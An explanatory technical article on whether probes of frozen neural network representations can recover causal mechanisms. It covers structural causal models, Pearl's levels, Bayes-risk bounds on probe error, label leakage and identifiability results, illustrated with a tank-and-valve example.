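# Causal mechanisms in frozen learned representations and the limits of probing for them

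## What does it mean to ask a frozen representation about a mechanism?

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer before it produces an output. The activations that a trained network computes from an input make up its representation of that input. Nobody assigns them a meaning in advance, so researchers who want to find out what they contain usually train a second, much smaller predictor, called a probe, to read a chosen quantity from them, such as the position of a robot's hand. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), a probe is typically a linear function, or sometimes a network with one or two hidden layers. Its size is limited because a powerful enough probe could compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the activations.

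Many of these networks are world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes, often given an agent's actions. An agent that plans with a world model relies on it to predict the consequences of actions correctly. Researchers therefore want to know whether the representation contains both the environment's current state and its mechanisms, meaning the rules by which each variable responds to its direct causes.

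Experimenters freeze a model before probing it so that it learns nothing during the test. In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026), the world model's parameters stay fixed while probes are trained to predict the positions of a robot's gripper and the cube it handles. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applies the same method to two learned simulators of the video games Breakout and Pong, and reports that a nearly linear function recovers the state of the game. Both papers use state probes, which recover the current state, but a probe for mechanisms has to recover something else.

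### A button, a valve, a tank and a gauge

The structural causal model (SCM) is the standard tool for stating mechanisms exactly. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an SCM as having background variables, whose causes lie outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. It also has the variables that the model explains, each with a function that computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables. The equations run one way, so if Y := U, then Y takes its value from U, and changing Y by hand does not change U. An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves every other equation unchanged.

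A water tank has a button A beside it and a valve U out of sight. The tank has a level Y, and a gauge R always shows the same value as Y. Each variable is 0 or 1, meaning released or pressed for the button, shut or open for the valve, and empty or full for the level and the gauge. The tank starts empty with the valve shut. Here are three ways to wire it. In the valve wiring, the button opens the valve and water runs in. In the pump wiring, the button starts a pump that fills the tank directly, and the valve stays shut. In the dial wiring, the button moves the gauge's needle, and a controller then fills the tank until the level matches the needle.

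| | Valve wiring | Pump wiring | Dial wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | U := A, Y := U, R := Y | U := 0, Y := A, R := Y | U := 0, R := A, Y := R |
| Leave the button alone | tank and gauge empty | tank and gauge empty | tank and gauge empty |
| Press the button | tank and gauge full | tank and gauge full | tank and gauge full |
| Press while holding the valve shut | tank empty | tank full | tank full |
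| Press while holding the gauge at empty | tank full | tank full | tank empty |
| What the button acts on first | U | Y | R |

Someone who sees only Y and R, and who can only press the button or leave it, gets identical data from all three. The wirings adapt two pairs of models from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, who use them to prove that environments can agree on everything a learner observes or gets rewarded for and still differ in what an action does first. (The next section turns this into a lower limit on the error of any probe.)

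"Is the tank full?" is a state question. The gauge reading gives the answer under every wiring, so a probe could score perfectly on it from a representation that contains nothing about the wiring. "What does the button act on?" is a mechanism question, and its answer is the button's direct target, which is U, Y or R. Predicting the effect of a press isn't enough to answer it, because pressing the button fills the tank in all three columns.

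A complete answer includes more than the target. Zhang and colleagues write it as a tuple (a, c, y, v, δ) of the action, the condition under which it works, the direct target, the value the target takes, and the delay. If a safety switch must be on and the valve opens two seconds after the press, the answer under the valve wiring is (press, switch on, U, open, two seconds). Each part can be wrong separately, with different practical consequences. An agent with the wrong target has no reason to check the valve when the tank stops filling, and one with the wrong delay may press again too soon.

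Zhang and colleagues define causal retention as a frozen state's ability to support answers to questions about a mechanism. Retention is exact when one fixed decoder, given only the learned state and the question, correctly answers every question in a set for every environment in a class. The experimenter has to decide on the questions and what counts as a correct answer independently of the learned state. Otherwise, the experimenter could look at what the model happens to contain and call that the mechanism.

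### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Adding rain to the valve wiring example shows how they differ. In this version, it rains on half of all days, rain also fills the tank, and the operator presses the button only on dry days.

At the level of association, we compare how often the tank is full on days when the operator pressed the button and on days when the operator did not. It is full on all of them, because it rained on every day without a press, so the button and the tank are unrelated in the log. At the level of intervention, we ask what happens if someone sets the button from outside, whatever the weather. The tank is full every day under do(A = 1) but only on the rainy half of days under do(A = 0), so the button has a substantial effect. A counterfactual question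 concerns one particular day. Suppose yesterday was dry, the operator pressed the button, and the tank filled. Without the press, the tank would not have filled, because we hold yesterday's dry weather fixed. The probability of one-half under do(A = 0) doesn't apply here because it averages over rainy and dry days.

An association can even be the opposite of the causal effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. Yet if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. The association is reversed because doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop in this population. The drug helps people with that resistance and harms everyone else. The counterfactual question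 is whether untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug, and only about 2% would have.

Their general theorem is that, for almost all SCMs, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the levels above it. ("Almost all" means that exceptions exist, but a randomly drawn SCM has probability zero of being one.) Even experimental data leave some counterfactual questions unanswered. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, explains that this is because nobody can take patients who have already had a drug and observe how they would have done without it.

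A world model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action may or may not belong on the second level, depending on where its training data came from. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give sufficient conditions for reading such a prediction as the effect of do(A = a). The main ones are that each action has some chance of occurring in each state, and that no unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. Otherwise, the model only predicts what tends to follow the action in data like the training data. A model that learned from the careful operator's log would predict a full tank whether or not the button was pressed. Recording the rain would not fix this, because the log contains no dry day on which the operator didn't press the button.

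Questions about direct targets are also on the second level, and they are demanding. Telling the three wirings apart required holding the valve or the gauge still while pressing the button.

### Three procedures under one name

"Interventional probing" can refer to at least three different experiments.

The most literal way to ask is to intervene in the environment and have the probe predict the effect. Zhang and colleagues do this with TD-MPC2, a published world model for simulated robots. They copy a saved state of the simulator, apply a small action in one copy and its exact opposite in the other, and divide the difference between the outcomes by the difference between the actions. They measure this response one, two and four steps later and test how well a probe on the frozen model predicts it. For the tank, this means pressing the button and comparing the probe's prediction with what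 happens to the water.

Another version changes the process behind the data, or what the parts of that process mean. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, then probed its activations for the robot's position and heading partway through a program. They then changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right" turned the robot left or, in a harsher variant, moved it forward. They recomputed the robot's path under the new meanings and trained a new probe on the old activations. The new probe did worse than the original, though the two should have done about equally well if the activations had held only a list of commands.

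A later paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), expresses the idea in terms of SCMs. The ideal comparison is do(the model trains on M′), where M′ is a world with different rules. Retraining a large model for each comparison takes too much compute, so the paper derives conditions under which retraining only the probe is enough. For the tank, this means rewiring it on paper, computing what would have happened, and testing whether a retrained probe can recover those results from the old activations as well as it recovers the original ones.

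Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, use the phrase for edits to the activations themselves. They train probes to find the directions in activation space that carry a feature, erase those directions (or everything else), run the rest of the network on the altered activations, and check whether its answers change. They don't change the tank. This procedure tests whether the model uses the information. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also stresses that successful decoding does not show whether it does.

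Much of the confusion here arises because there are two causal systems involved, the environment and the network. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's levels to the network. If a probe can predict from one layer whether a chatbot will refuse a request, that is an association. It shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. Replacing the activations and seeing refusals change gives interventional evidence, for the conditions tested. In the tank example, a probe may correctly predict what do(A = 1) does to the water. That effect is an interventional fact about the environment, but the probe's success is still only associational evidence about the network. The network might not use the information in its own forecasts at all.

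### Frozen weights and frozen activations

"Frozen state" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a network's weights or its activations. Training sets the weights, which are then the same for every input. The activations depend on both the weights and the input. The weights therefore hold what the network learned in training, while the activations can also hold information from the current input.

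A model trained for a thousand hours on one valve-wired tank could have that tank's wiring in its weights. A model trained on many tanks with different wirings has to infer a new tank's wiring from that tank's recent history, and anything it infers is in its activations rather than its weights.

Zhang and colleagues describe one of their main experiments as a test of whether mechanism answers are retained inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model. They froze the model and gave it prompts of about 700 tokens (word fragments). Each prompt contained a record of controlled interventions, with two repetitions per action, followed by a yes-or-no question about a direct target or a delay. The actions and states had neutral names, reshuffled for every family of environments, so that no recurring name could reveal the mechanism. The answers were never in the model's weights, so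 a successful probe reads what the network worked out from the prompt, which is worth knowing but different from what the network retained from training.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates state from mechanism unusually clearly. In its simulated environment, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical, and the simulator samples new values for each object's mass, drag and contact stiffness at the start of every episode. An object that glides freely slows down according to |v(t)| = |v(0)|e^(−γt), where v is its velocity and γ its drag. Its speed at a given moment is part of the state, while its drag is part of the mechanism and isn't visible in any single frame. The model can learn the general law in its weights during training, but the drag of a particular object can only be in the activations, so the probe reads those after the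 model has processed 16 steps.

### Why the mechanism has to vary

A more basic reason to redraw the physics is that a probe's score carries no information about the representation if the label never changes. If every test example comes from the same valve-wired tank, the right answer to "what does the button act on?" is always U. A probe that ignores its input and always returns U then scores 100%, even on the activations of an untrained network. The measure that Tan and colleagues use is undefined in this case. It is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the spread of the true values around their mean, and that spread is zero for a constant.

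Varying the condition is of limited help. If the safety switch is on in some examples and off in others, the right answer is sometimes U and sometimes nothing. But the probe only needs to read the position of the switch, which is a state, and it can learn the rule "on means U" from its own training labels. A state probe can therefore be mistaken for a mechanism probe whenever one fixed rule covers all the examples.

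Jin and Rinard encountered a version of this problem in their 2023 experiment. About a fifth of the way through training, their language model produced the same program for every task, repeating the command to pick up a marker nine times. Probe scores in this early phase were erratic and sometimes high. The programs varied so little that the probe had almost nothing to learn. The apparent success disappeared when they compared these scores with those of a probe for the altered commands.

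A meaningful test therefore needs environments with different mechanisms. In the tank example, the tanks would look alike from outside, but some would have the valve wiring, some the pump and some the dial. The model's input must also depend on which mechanism a tank has. If the model only ever receives presses and gauge readings, the label varies from tank to tank but the input does not, so no probe can do better than guessing.

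## How does the training signal limit what any probe can recover?

A learner that can only press the button and read the tank and gauge gets the same data from all three wirings, however long it trains. Zhang and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the error of any probe. The bound depends on what training reveals about the environment, so a larger network or a better decoder can't reduce it.

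### Environments that produce the same data

The learning signal is everything about the environment that training lets the model see or be graded on, such as camera frames, rewards or rankings of actions. Formally, it is a function τ that maps an environment M to τ(M), a probability distribution over training data. Using the whole distribution is equivalent to giving the learner unlimited data, so any remaining limit is not due to a shortage of examples. The distribution also depends on how the learner or operator chooses actions. For the same tank, the operator who pressed the button only on dry days produces a different signal from one who presses it at random.

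Two environments belong to the same equivalence class if τ returns the same distribution for both. The correct answer to mechanism question z in environment M is g_M(z). The signal is sufficient for a set of questions if, for every z in the set, g_M(z) is the same for all environments in the same class. The three wirings form one class when the learner can only press the button and read the dials. That signal is sufficient for "is the tank full after a press?", because the answer is yes under every wiring, but not for "what does the button act on?", whose answer depends on the wiring.

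The same condition appeared earlier in research on reward learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour or from human preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that many reward functions fit the same data, even when the data are unlimited. This ambiguity is harmless if all the functions lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy. They also prove that if an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for some use, so is anything computed from it. This result is the core of the argument about frozen states below.

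The equivalence class of causal structures that fit the same observations can be huge. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) gives an example with n binary variables arranged in a tree, where the root is a fair coin flip and every other variable copies its parent. In every such tree, the variables are all 0 half the time and all 1 the other half, so the trees cannot be distinguished by observation alone. There are n^(n−1) such trees, or a billion for ten variables. Intervening to set one variable to 0 reveals which variables are downstream of it, because those become 0 and the others stay random.

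### The smallest possible error

Suppose an experimenter draws an environment at random from a known prior, and independently draws a question z. A decoder gets the signal T = τ(M) and the question, and has to return an answer. Several answers may still be possible given T and z, each with some probability, and a decoder that returns g is wrong with probability 1 − P(g | T, z). The best it can do is return the most probable answer every time. Its average error is then

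B = E[1 − max_g P(g | T, z)],

where E is the average over signals and questions. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes risk. Random guessing can't improve on it, since a random choice only averages the error rates of the individual answers.

If the three wirings are equally likely, the best decoder correctly identifies the button's direct target a third of the time, so its error rate B is 2/3. If 80% of tanks have the valve wiring, the best decoder always answers "the valve", and B falls to 0.2.

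B is zero exactly when the signal is sufficient, provided that every environment has positive probability under the prior and every question has some chance of being asked. If B is zero, only one answer has positive probability for each combination of signal and question, so two environments with the same signal must have the same answers. Conversely, if all the environments in each class have the same answers, a decoder can always answer correctly by looking up the class from the signal and returning the shared answer.

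When the signal is not sufficient, comparing two environments can give a lower bound on the decoder's worst-case error. Suppose two environments have identical signals but disagree on 30% of questions. The decoder receives the same input in both, so it behaves identically. On a disputed question, any answer that is right in one environment is wrong in the other, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 1. Over all questions, the two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.30, and the larger is at least 0.15. In general, if the environments disagree on a fraction ρ of questions, the worst-case error is at least ρ/2. A decoder can reach 0.15 in both environments by flipping a coin on each disputed question.

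The prior over the two environments changes the average error but not this worst case. If one environment comes up 90% of the time, a decoder can always answer as if it were in that one. It is then wrong only on 30% of the questions in the other 10% of cases, so a probe can score 97% on average with no information about which environment it is in. In the rarer environment the same decoder still gets 30% of questions wrong, and no decoder can bring the error below 15% in both. A high average score on mechanism questions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each mechanism was in the test.

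Zhang and colleagues extend the result to multi-part and numerical answers. The smallest error for a complete answer (condition, target, value and delay) is between the smallest error for its hardest part and the sum of the smallest errors for all its parts. If the signal forces an error of 0.2 on targets and 0.1 on delays but fully determines the other parts, the best decoder gets the complete answer wrong between 20% and 30% of the time. For numerical answers, the decoder can reduce its worst-case error by choosing the midpoint between the possible values. If a valve opens after two seconds in one tank and after six in an indistinguishable one, an answer of four seconds is off by two in both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error.

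### Why training cannot beat the limit

So far the decoder has had the entire data distribution. A real probe has only a frozen state S, which training computed from a finite dataset and random choices such as the initial weights. Suppose some decoder of S had an average error below B. Anyone who knew T could then draw a dataset from it, train the same network, apply the same decoder, and achieve the same error. But B is the lowest error possible for someone who knows T, so no such decoder exists. This argument holds for any architecture, loss function and optimiser.

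The limit assumes that the training data depend on the environment only through T. A language model whose pretraining data included the tank's wiring diagram could exceed the limit unless the experimenter counts the diagram as part of the signal.

Adding noise to an experiment's results can't lower the Bayes risk, because someone with the clean results could add the noise themselves and so use every decision rule available with the noisy results, and possibly better ones. Training a network is a complicated way of adding noise in this sense. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) traces the result about Bayes risk to the statistician David Blackwell, who studied when one experiment is more informative than another for every possible decision.

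The same reasoning shows that a richer signal never raises B, where "richer" means that the old signal can be computed from the new one. In the tank example, with equal priors:

| What the learner can do | Wirings it still confuses | Smallest error on the direct target |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | valve, pump, dial | 2/3 |
| Also hold the gauge at empty | valve, pump | 1/3 |
| Also hold the valve shut | none | 0 |

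In the middle row, the learner recognises the dial wiring, which comes up a third of the time, and has to guess between the other two wirings. Replacing a camera with a touch sensor would not count as making the signal richer, because the camera's images can't be reconstructed from touch.

This guarantee applies to the best possible decoder and can fail for the small probes that researchers use. Van Rooyen shows that the argument holds for a restricted set of decision rules only if processing the input before applying an allowed rule gives another allowed rule. Certain fairness constraints meet this condition, but linear probes don't, because a nonlinear step followed by a linear probe is generally not a linear probe. An extra sensor could therefore lead a network to rearrange its activations so that a linear probe does worse, even though the activations contain more information. Van Rooyen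 leaves limits on computation to future work.

A larger network doesn't help either. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) define a class of neural networks that can represent any SCM exactly, at all three of Pearl's levels. They prove that Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem about those levels holds for these networks too, so a network that could represent the right mechanism can match the observational data perfectly and still be wrong about interventions.

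Their remedy is to build assumptions about the causal structure into the network. An assumption removes environments from the set that the bound considers. An engineer who knows that gauges in this plant never control tanks can rule out the dial wiring, which lowers the smallest error from 2/3 to 1/2. B therefore depends on the set of environments and the prior that the experimenter picks. If the experimenter gives the dial wiring a probability of one in a million, the average penalty for ignoring it is close to zero. The theorem is exact, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether the model might meet the confusable environments.

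### What experiments can and cannot add

If the ambiguity comes from passive data, a modest number of experiments can remove it. Emadi constructs a family with one root, a layer of m variables that copy it, and a second layer of m variables that each depend on the root and on an unknown selection from the first layer. There are 2^(m²) possible wirings, and all of them produce the same observations. If we set a first-layer variable to 0, the probability that a given second-layer variable is 0 is 1 if the two are connected and 1/2 if they aren't. When both cases are equally likely, any learner that only has observations misestimates this probability by at least 1/4 on average, which is half the distance between the two values. But if each experiment reveals its exact outcome distribution, m experiments are enough to identify the whole wiring, and in the worst case all m are necessary. For m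 = 10, ten experiments can therefore distinguish among 2^100 possible wirings.

Some counterfactual questions remain open even after every experiment that sets variables to fixed values. In another of Emadi's constructions, the output is either a fair coin flip that ignores the input, or the same flip reversed whenever the input is 1. In both cases, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever value the input is set to. But changing the input on a particular occasion would have changed the output only in the second case. The experiments can't distinguish the two cases, so the Bayes risk for a question about that change remains positive.

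### Finite data

Two environments may also have slightly different signals, so that unlimited data would separate them but the available data don't. Zhang and colleagues show that if the environments disagree on a fraction ρ of questions, then

worst-case error ≥ (ρ/2)(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two training datasets, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when a learner can always tell them apart. The proof follows the earlier argument, except that a decoder's behavior can now differ between the two environments by at most as much as the distributions do.

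For N independent samples, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(Nd/2). Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per sample, which measures how quickly samples reveal which distribution they come from (one can use whichever direction gives the smaller value). The bound becomes

worst-case error ≥ (ρ/2)(1 − √(Nd/2)).

Suppose that ρ = 0.3, N = 50 and d = 0.002, which is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 53% of the time. Then Nd/2 = 0.05, its square root is about 0.224, and the error is at least 0.15 × (1 − 0.224), or about 0.116. Fifty samples therefore reduce the lower bound only from 0.15 to 0.116, and 200 samples reduce it to about 0.083.

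At N = 1,000 the formula gives zero because Pinsker's inequality is too loose there, which does not prove that a learner could succeed. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares Pinsker's inequality with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is tighter once the total divergence Nd exceeds about 1.594, or at roughly 800 samples here. At 1,000 samples, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives a minimum error of about 0.01. In the example with 50 samples, the total divergence is only 0.1, so Pinsker's inequality is tighter.

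The version with N and d also assumes independent samples, but an agent that picks its next action based on what it has seen produces dependent ones. The version with total variation does not need the independence assumption.

### Five ways to share a signal

Zhang and colleagues prove that several common signals are insufficient by constructing a pair of environments for each. Here they are in terms of the tank, with a reward of 1 when it is full:

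| Shared signal | One environment | The other environment | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and best policy | The action fills the tank directly | The action opens a valve, which fills the tank | Direct target |
| Ranking of actions | As above, plus an action that does nothing | As above, plus an action that does nothing | Direct target |
| Causal graph | The action fills a half-full tank | The action empties a half-full tank | Value |
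| Level and gauge readings | The action fills the tank and the gauge follows | The action moves the gauge and the tank follows | Direct target |
| Passive data | The action works with probability p | The action works only if a hidden switch is on, which has probability p | Condition |

If the experimenter asks only the question on which a pair disagrees, then ρ = 1 and every decoder has a worst-case error of at least 1/2.

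The reward pair shows a limit of learning from reward alone. Every policy earns the same rewards in both environments, so trial and error can't tell them apart. (A later section covers whether good performance on many different tasks would.) A camera pointed at the valve would distinguish them, since the valve stays shut when the action fills the tank directly. Most world models learn from images or sensor readings as well as rewards, so this pair doesn't show that they miss the mechanism. The gauge pair is more of a problem for them because everything in view is the same in both environments.

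Unlike the other signals, the causal graph is already a causal description. But an arrow from the action to the tank could mean that the action fills the tank or empties it, after a short or long delay. A method that recovers the graph perfectly can therefore still fail on questions about mechanism.

The passive-data pair is less convincing. An SCM represents an action that works with probability p by including a background variable that determines whether it works on each occasion. This variable plays the same role as the hidden switch, so the two environments have the same equations, except that the experimenter treats the variable as a condition in one and as noise in the other. This difference matters only if someone can read the switch, set it, or find that it stays on for several trials in a row.

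*Trivium* (2026) describes another pair of environments, for learners that only observe outcomes. In one environment X causes Y, and in the other X and Y are correlated, but X does not cause Y. The learner's choices never change the distribution of X and Y, so exploring more doesn't help. An experimental intervention can distinguish the two environments with a logarithmic number of samples.

### Baselines in small simulated worlds

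Zhang and colleagues also tested learning methods on eight generated families of small worlds with noise, sensor copies and hidden conditions. Their method, Causal Core, keeps a table of mechanisms and adds an entry only after comparisons of an action with a reference action support it. Conditional discovery looks for changes in the environment's behaviour that depend on the action, and tuple lift converts these dependencies into complete mechanism answers. The latent world model and the transition probe are neural networks that learn to predict what happens next. The experimenters freeze these networks and then extract mechanisms from them.

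All methods in the table received the same trajectories. Target F1 combines the share of reported action–target pairs that are correct with the share of true pairs that the method found, and a perfect score is 1. Some baselines also have a variant in which the experimenters removed the known sensor copies. The last column counts the nonexistent hidden conditions that each method reported.

| Method | Target F1 | False targets | Sensor copies reported as targets | False hidden conditions |
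|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Core | 0.79 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuple lift, copies removed | 0.79 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Conditional discovery, copies removed | 0.76 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Tuple lift | 0.65 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| Conditional discovery | 0.64 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Transition probe, copies removed | 0.48 | 25.4 | 0 | 21.2 |
| Transition probe | 0.40 | 38.6 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
| Latent world model, copies removed | 0.32 | 43.6 | 0 | 39.9 |
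| Latent world model | 0.24 | 48.7 | 16.3 | 46.8 |

The latent world model predicted the next value of each binary variable with an accuracy of 0.905, so its low F1 doesn't come from poor prediction. It reported dozens of targets that weren't there. Removing the sensor copies raised its F1 only from 0.24 to 0.32.

Every method in this table had the same trajectories, and two of them reached 0.79, so the data contained the information needed for that score. The world model's shortfall must therefore come from its training or from the decoder, and the table can't demonstrate the bound. Zhang and colleagues caution that the neural rows show only that accurate prediction did not make the mechanisms recoverable by the decoders they tried, so a different decoder might do better.

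In the table, tuple lift matches Causal Core on targets once the sensor copies are removed, and their 95% intervals (0.749 to 0.837 and 0.740 to 0.839) overlap almost completely. Causal Core's advantage is that it identified the copied variables without help and reported no false hidden conditions. Its recall for mechanisms with hidden conditions was 0.46, slightly below the 0.50 of tuple lift with the copies removed.

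### Labels can leak the answer

The bound assumes that the decoder has no information about the environment beyond the frozen state and the question. Experimenters can easily break this assumption by accident, because a probe has to learn from labelled examples. If the labels come from the environment the experimenter is asking about, they give the probe information that was never in the learning signal.

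In the extreme case, all of a probe's examples come from one tank, so it always gives the same answer. It is right every time, although the bound limits accuracy from button presses and gauge readings to one in three. The theorem still holds because the probe learned the answer from the experimenter's labels, not from the network.

A few labels are enough to distinguish the two environments whose answers differ on 30% of questions, and probes usually train on hundreds. A single label for a question on which the answers differ identifies the environment. The chance that k randomly chosen labeled questions include none of these is 0.7^k. With equal priors, the smallest possible average error therefore falls from 0.15 to 0.15 × 0.7^k, which is about 0.025 after five labels and 0.004 after ten.

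This problem is specific to facts that stay the same throughout an environment. A tank's wiring is the same in every example from that tank, so one label reveals the answer for all the others. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) studies probes that read a language model's activations to find where its reasoning goes wrong, and notes that a training label selects a function without adding information. This is true in that setting because the correct answer depends on the particular piece of reasoning, so labels from other pieces only teach the probe how to read the activations.

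The bound applies to some of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments but not others. They fitted each TD-MPC2 decoder to 900 interventions in the same simulated robot task whose responses it then had to predict, so the bound doesn't apply to those initial scores. For Qwen, they avoided this overlap by training the probes on 12 families of environments and testing them on six others. Tan and colleagues also avoided it, by fitting and testing their probes on separate episodes with newly drawn physics. If the probe's labels are instead counted as part of the learning signal, the bound applies again, but to a richer signal than the one that trained the model.

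Data that a model receives after training also count as part of the signal that limits what a probe can recover from the states the model computes afterwards. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) argues that a system can learn strategies for experimenting from passive training alone, and use them once it can act. This is compatible with the bound, because a model that learned from recordings how to test valves gets new data about a new tank when it tests that tank's valve.

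### A sufficient signal is no guarantee

A Bayes risk of zero means that some decoder with access to the full data distribution would answer every question correctly, but the trained state may not contain the answers. A network could learn from perfectly informative data and discard everything the questions are about without changing this bound. Guarantees about what training keeps have to come from the objective, which the next section covers.

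*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) gives a small example of such a loss. A system variable s and an environment variable e both evolve over time, and e influences s. The encoder observes both exactly, but has to compress them into one number and then predict that number's next value. Keeping only s gives a squared error of 0.174, and keeping only e gives 0.100. The best encoder keeps a nearly equal mix of the two, with an error of 0.074. A probe cannot recover s exactly from this mix alone, even though the encoder observed s exactly.

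Liu concludes that predictive training in general tracks whatever is easiest to predict instead of what matters causally, but this claim is much broader than the example. The covariances in the paper imply that the winning mix has a variance of about 0.074, almost equal to its prediction error. The two variables nearly cancel out in this mix, so the error is small because the encoder's output hardly changes, not because the encoder predicts it well. An objective that divided the error by the variance would choose a different mix. The example also forces the encoder to discard information by limiting it to one number, while real world models have hundreds of dimensions or more.

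Tan and colleagues found a loss of readable information in a less restricted model. They trained a supervised network to predict the stiffness of objects in PokeWorld from images, touch readings and finger movements. It scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always answering with the average. A linear probe scored about 0 on a world model that received the same inputs but didn't have to predict touch.

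## When does a training objective pin down the mechanism?

Guarantees about what a trained network keeps are called identifiability results. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the objective together determine it, up to a stated ambiguity such as the order of the variables. The quantities are usually latent variables, which the learner observes only through some function of them, such as a camera image.

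### Images alone leave the variables open

Suppose a camera photographs two tanks whose levels are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and a network summarises each image in two numbers. Those numbers could be the two levels. But the network could also replace each level with the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile (90% becomes 1.28 and 50% becomes 0), rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert both values back to percentages. An image of tanks at 90% and 50% would then have the coordinates 82% and 82%. The new coordinates are still independent and evenly spread, and because every step is reversible, they determine the image as exactly as the real levels do. A collection of still images therefore can't show which pair is the real one.

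The same construction works for any distribution of latent variables, because some invertible function always turns them into independent Gaussians. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) starts from this lemma. The negative result goes back to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), and Locatello and colleagues (2019) made a similar point about separating the factors behind images without labels.

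Causal representation learning, which tries to recover latent causal variables from raw observations, looks for ways to distinguish the real variables from scrambled versions that fit equally well. Changes over time can do this if the two levels drift at different speeds, because the slower one is then easier to predict from its own past than any mixture of the two. Interventions can also do it, since filling only the first tank changes one real level but both scrambled coordinates. Varied actions work if they change the behaviour of different variables in different ways. A learner's bias toward simple functions may also help.

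### A preference for simple functions

Zhang, Chen and Chen study this preference with variables that are all +1 or −1. Any function of such variables can be written as a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of variables in the largest product. Suppose the true variables are the states of a valve (open or shut) and a pump (on or off), with open and on both coded as +1. A scrambled representation could instead store the pump's state and whether the two values match. Whether they match then has degree 1 instead of 2, but the valve's state has degree 2 instead of 1, because the network has to multiply the two stored values to recover it.

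If every possible task is equally likely, these gains and losses cancel out, and all representations that keep the necessary information are equally complex on average. This no longer holds if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are more common. Then, as the number of tasks goes to infinity, a learner that solves every task while minimising total degree recovers each variable up to order and sign. With only one task, building a shared representation first never lowers the total degree.

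The tasks therefore provide the information about which variables are real, and the preference for simplicity lets the learner use it. The theorem requires some degree-1 tasks in the mix, in which the latent variables are the outputs, although the paper conjectures that this is often unnecessary. It also requires that the functions that are simple for the network are the ones that are simple in the world. For some architectures that don't meet this condition, the theorem implies a scrambled representation. The theorem doesn't include time or actions, so it covers the variables but not the rules that change them.

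### Predicting in representation space

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. An encoder turns both into representations, and training makes the second predictable from the first. The network doesn't reconstruct pixels, so it need not store details like the texture of a wall. But training could also meet this objective by giving every image the same representation, which would carry no information about the image. LeJEPA, a version by Balestriero and LeCun, prevents this by pushing the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which has unit variance in every direction. It has no separate predictor and instead pulls the two representations in each pair together.

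Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this recovers the latent state under the following assumptions. The world has N independent standard Gaussian variables z. Between the two observations, each of them moves according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for all variables. The representation h(z) has N dimensions and is exactly Gaussian. Its average squared distance between the two observations is then at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The camera can distort the state in any nonlinear way, provided the image still determines it.

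The proof splits each learned coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has correlation ρ across the pair, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. A coordinate whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855, so the encoder can always increase the correlation by removing the nonlinear parts.

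Linear recovery requires the Gaussian assumption. Klindt and colleagues also prove that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a stationary process (one whose distribution stays the same over time), Gaussian worlds are the only ones where every optimal representation is linear in the true state. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a variable still always rises or always falls as the variable increases, but not linearly.

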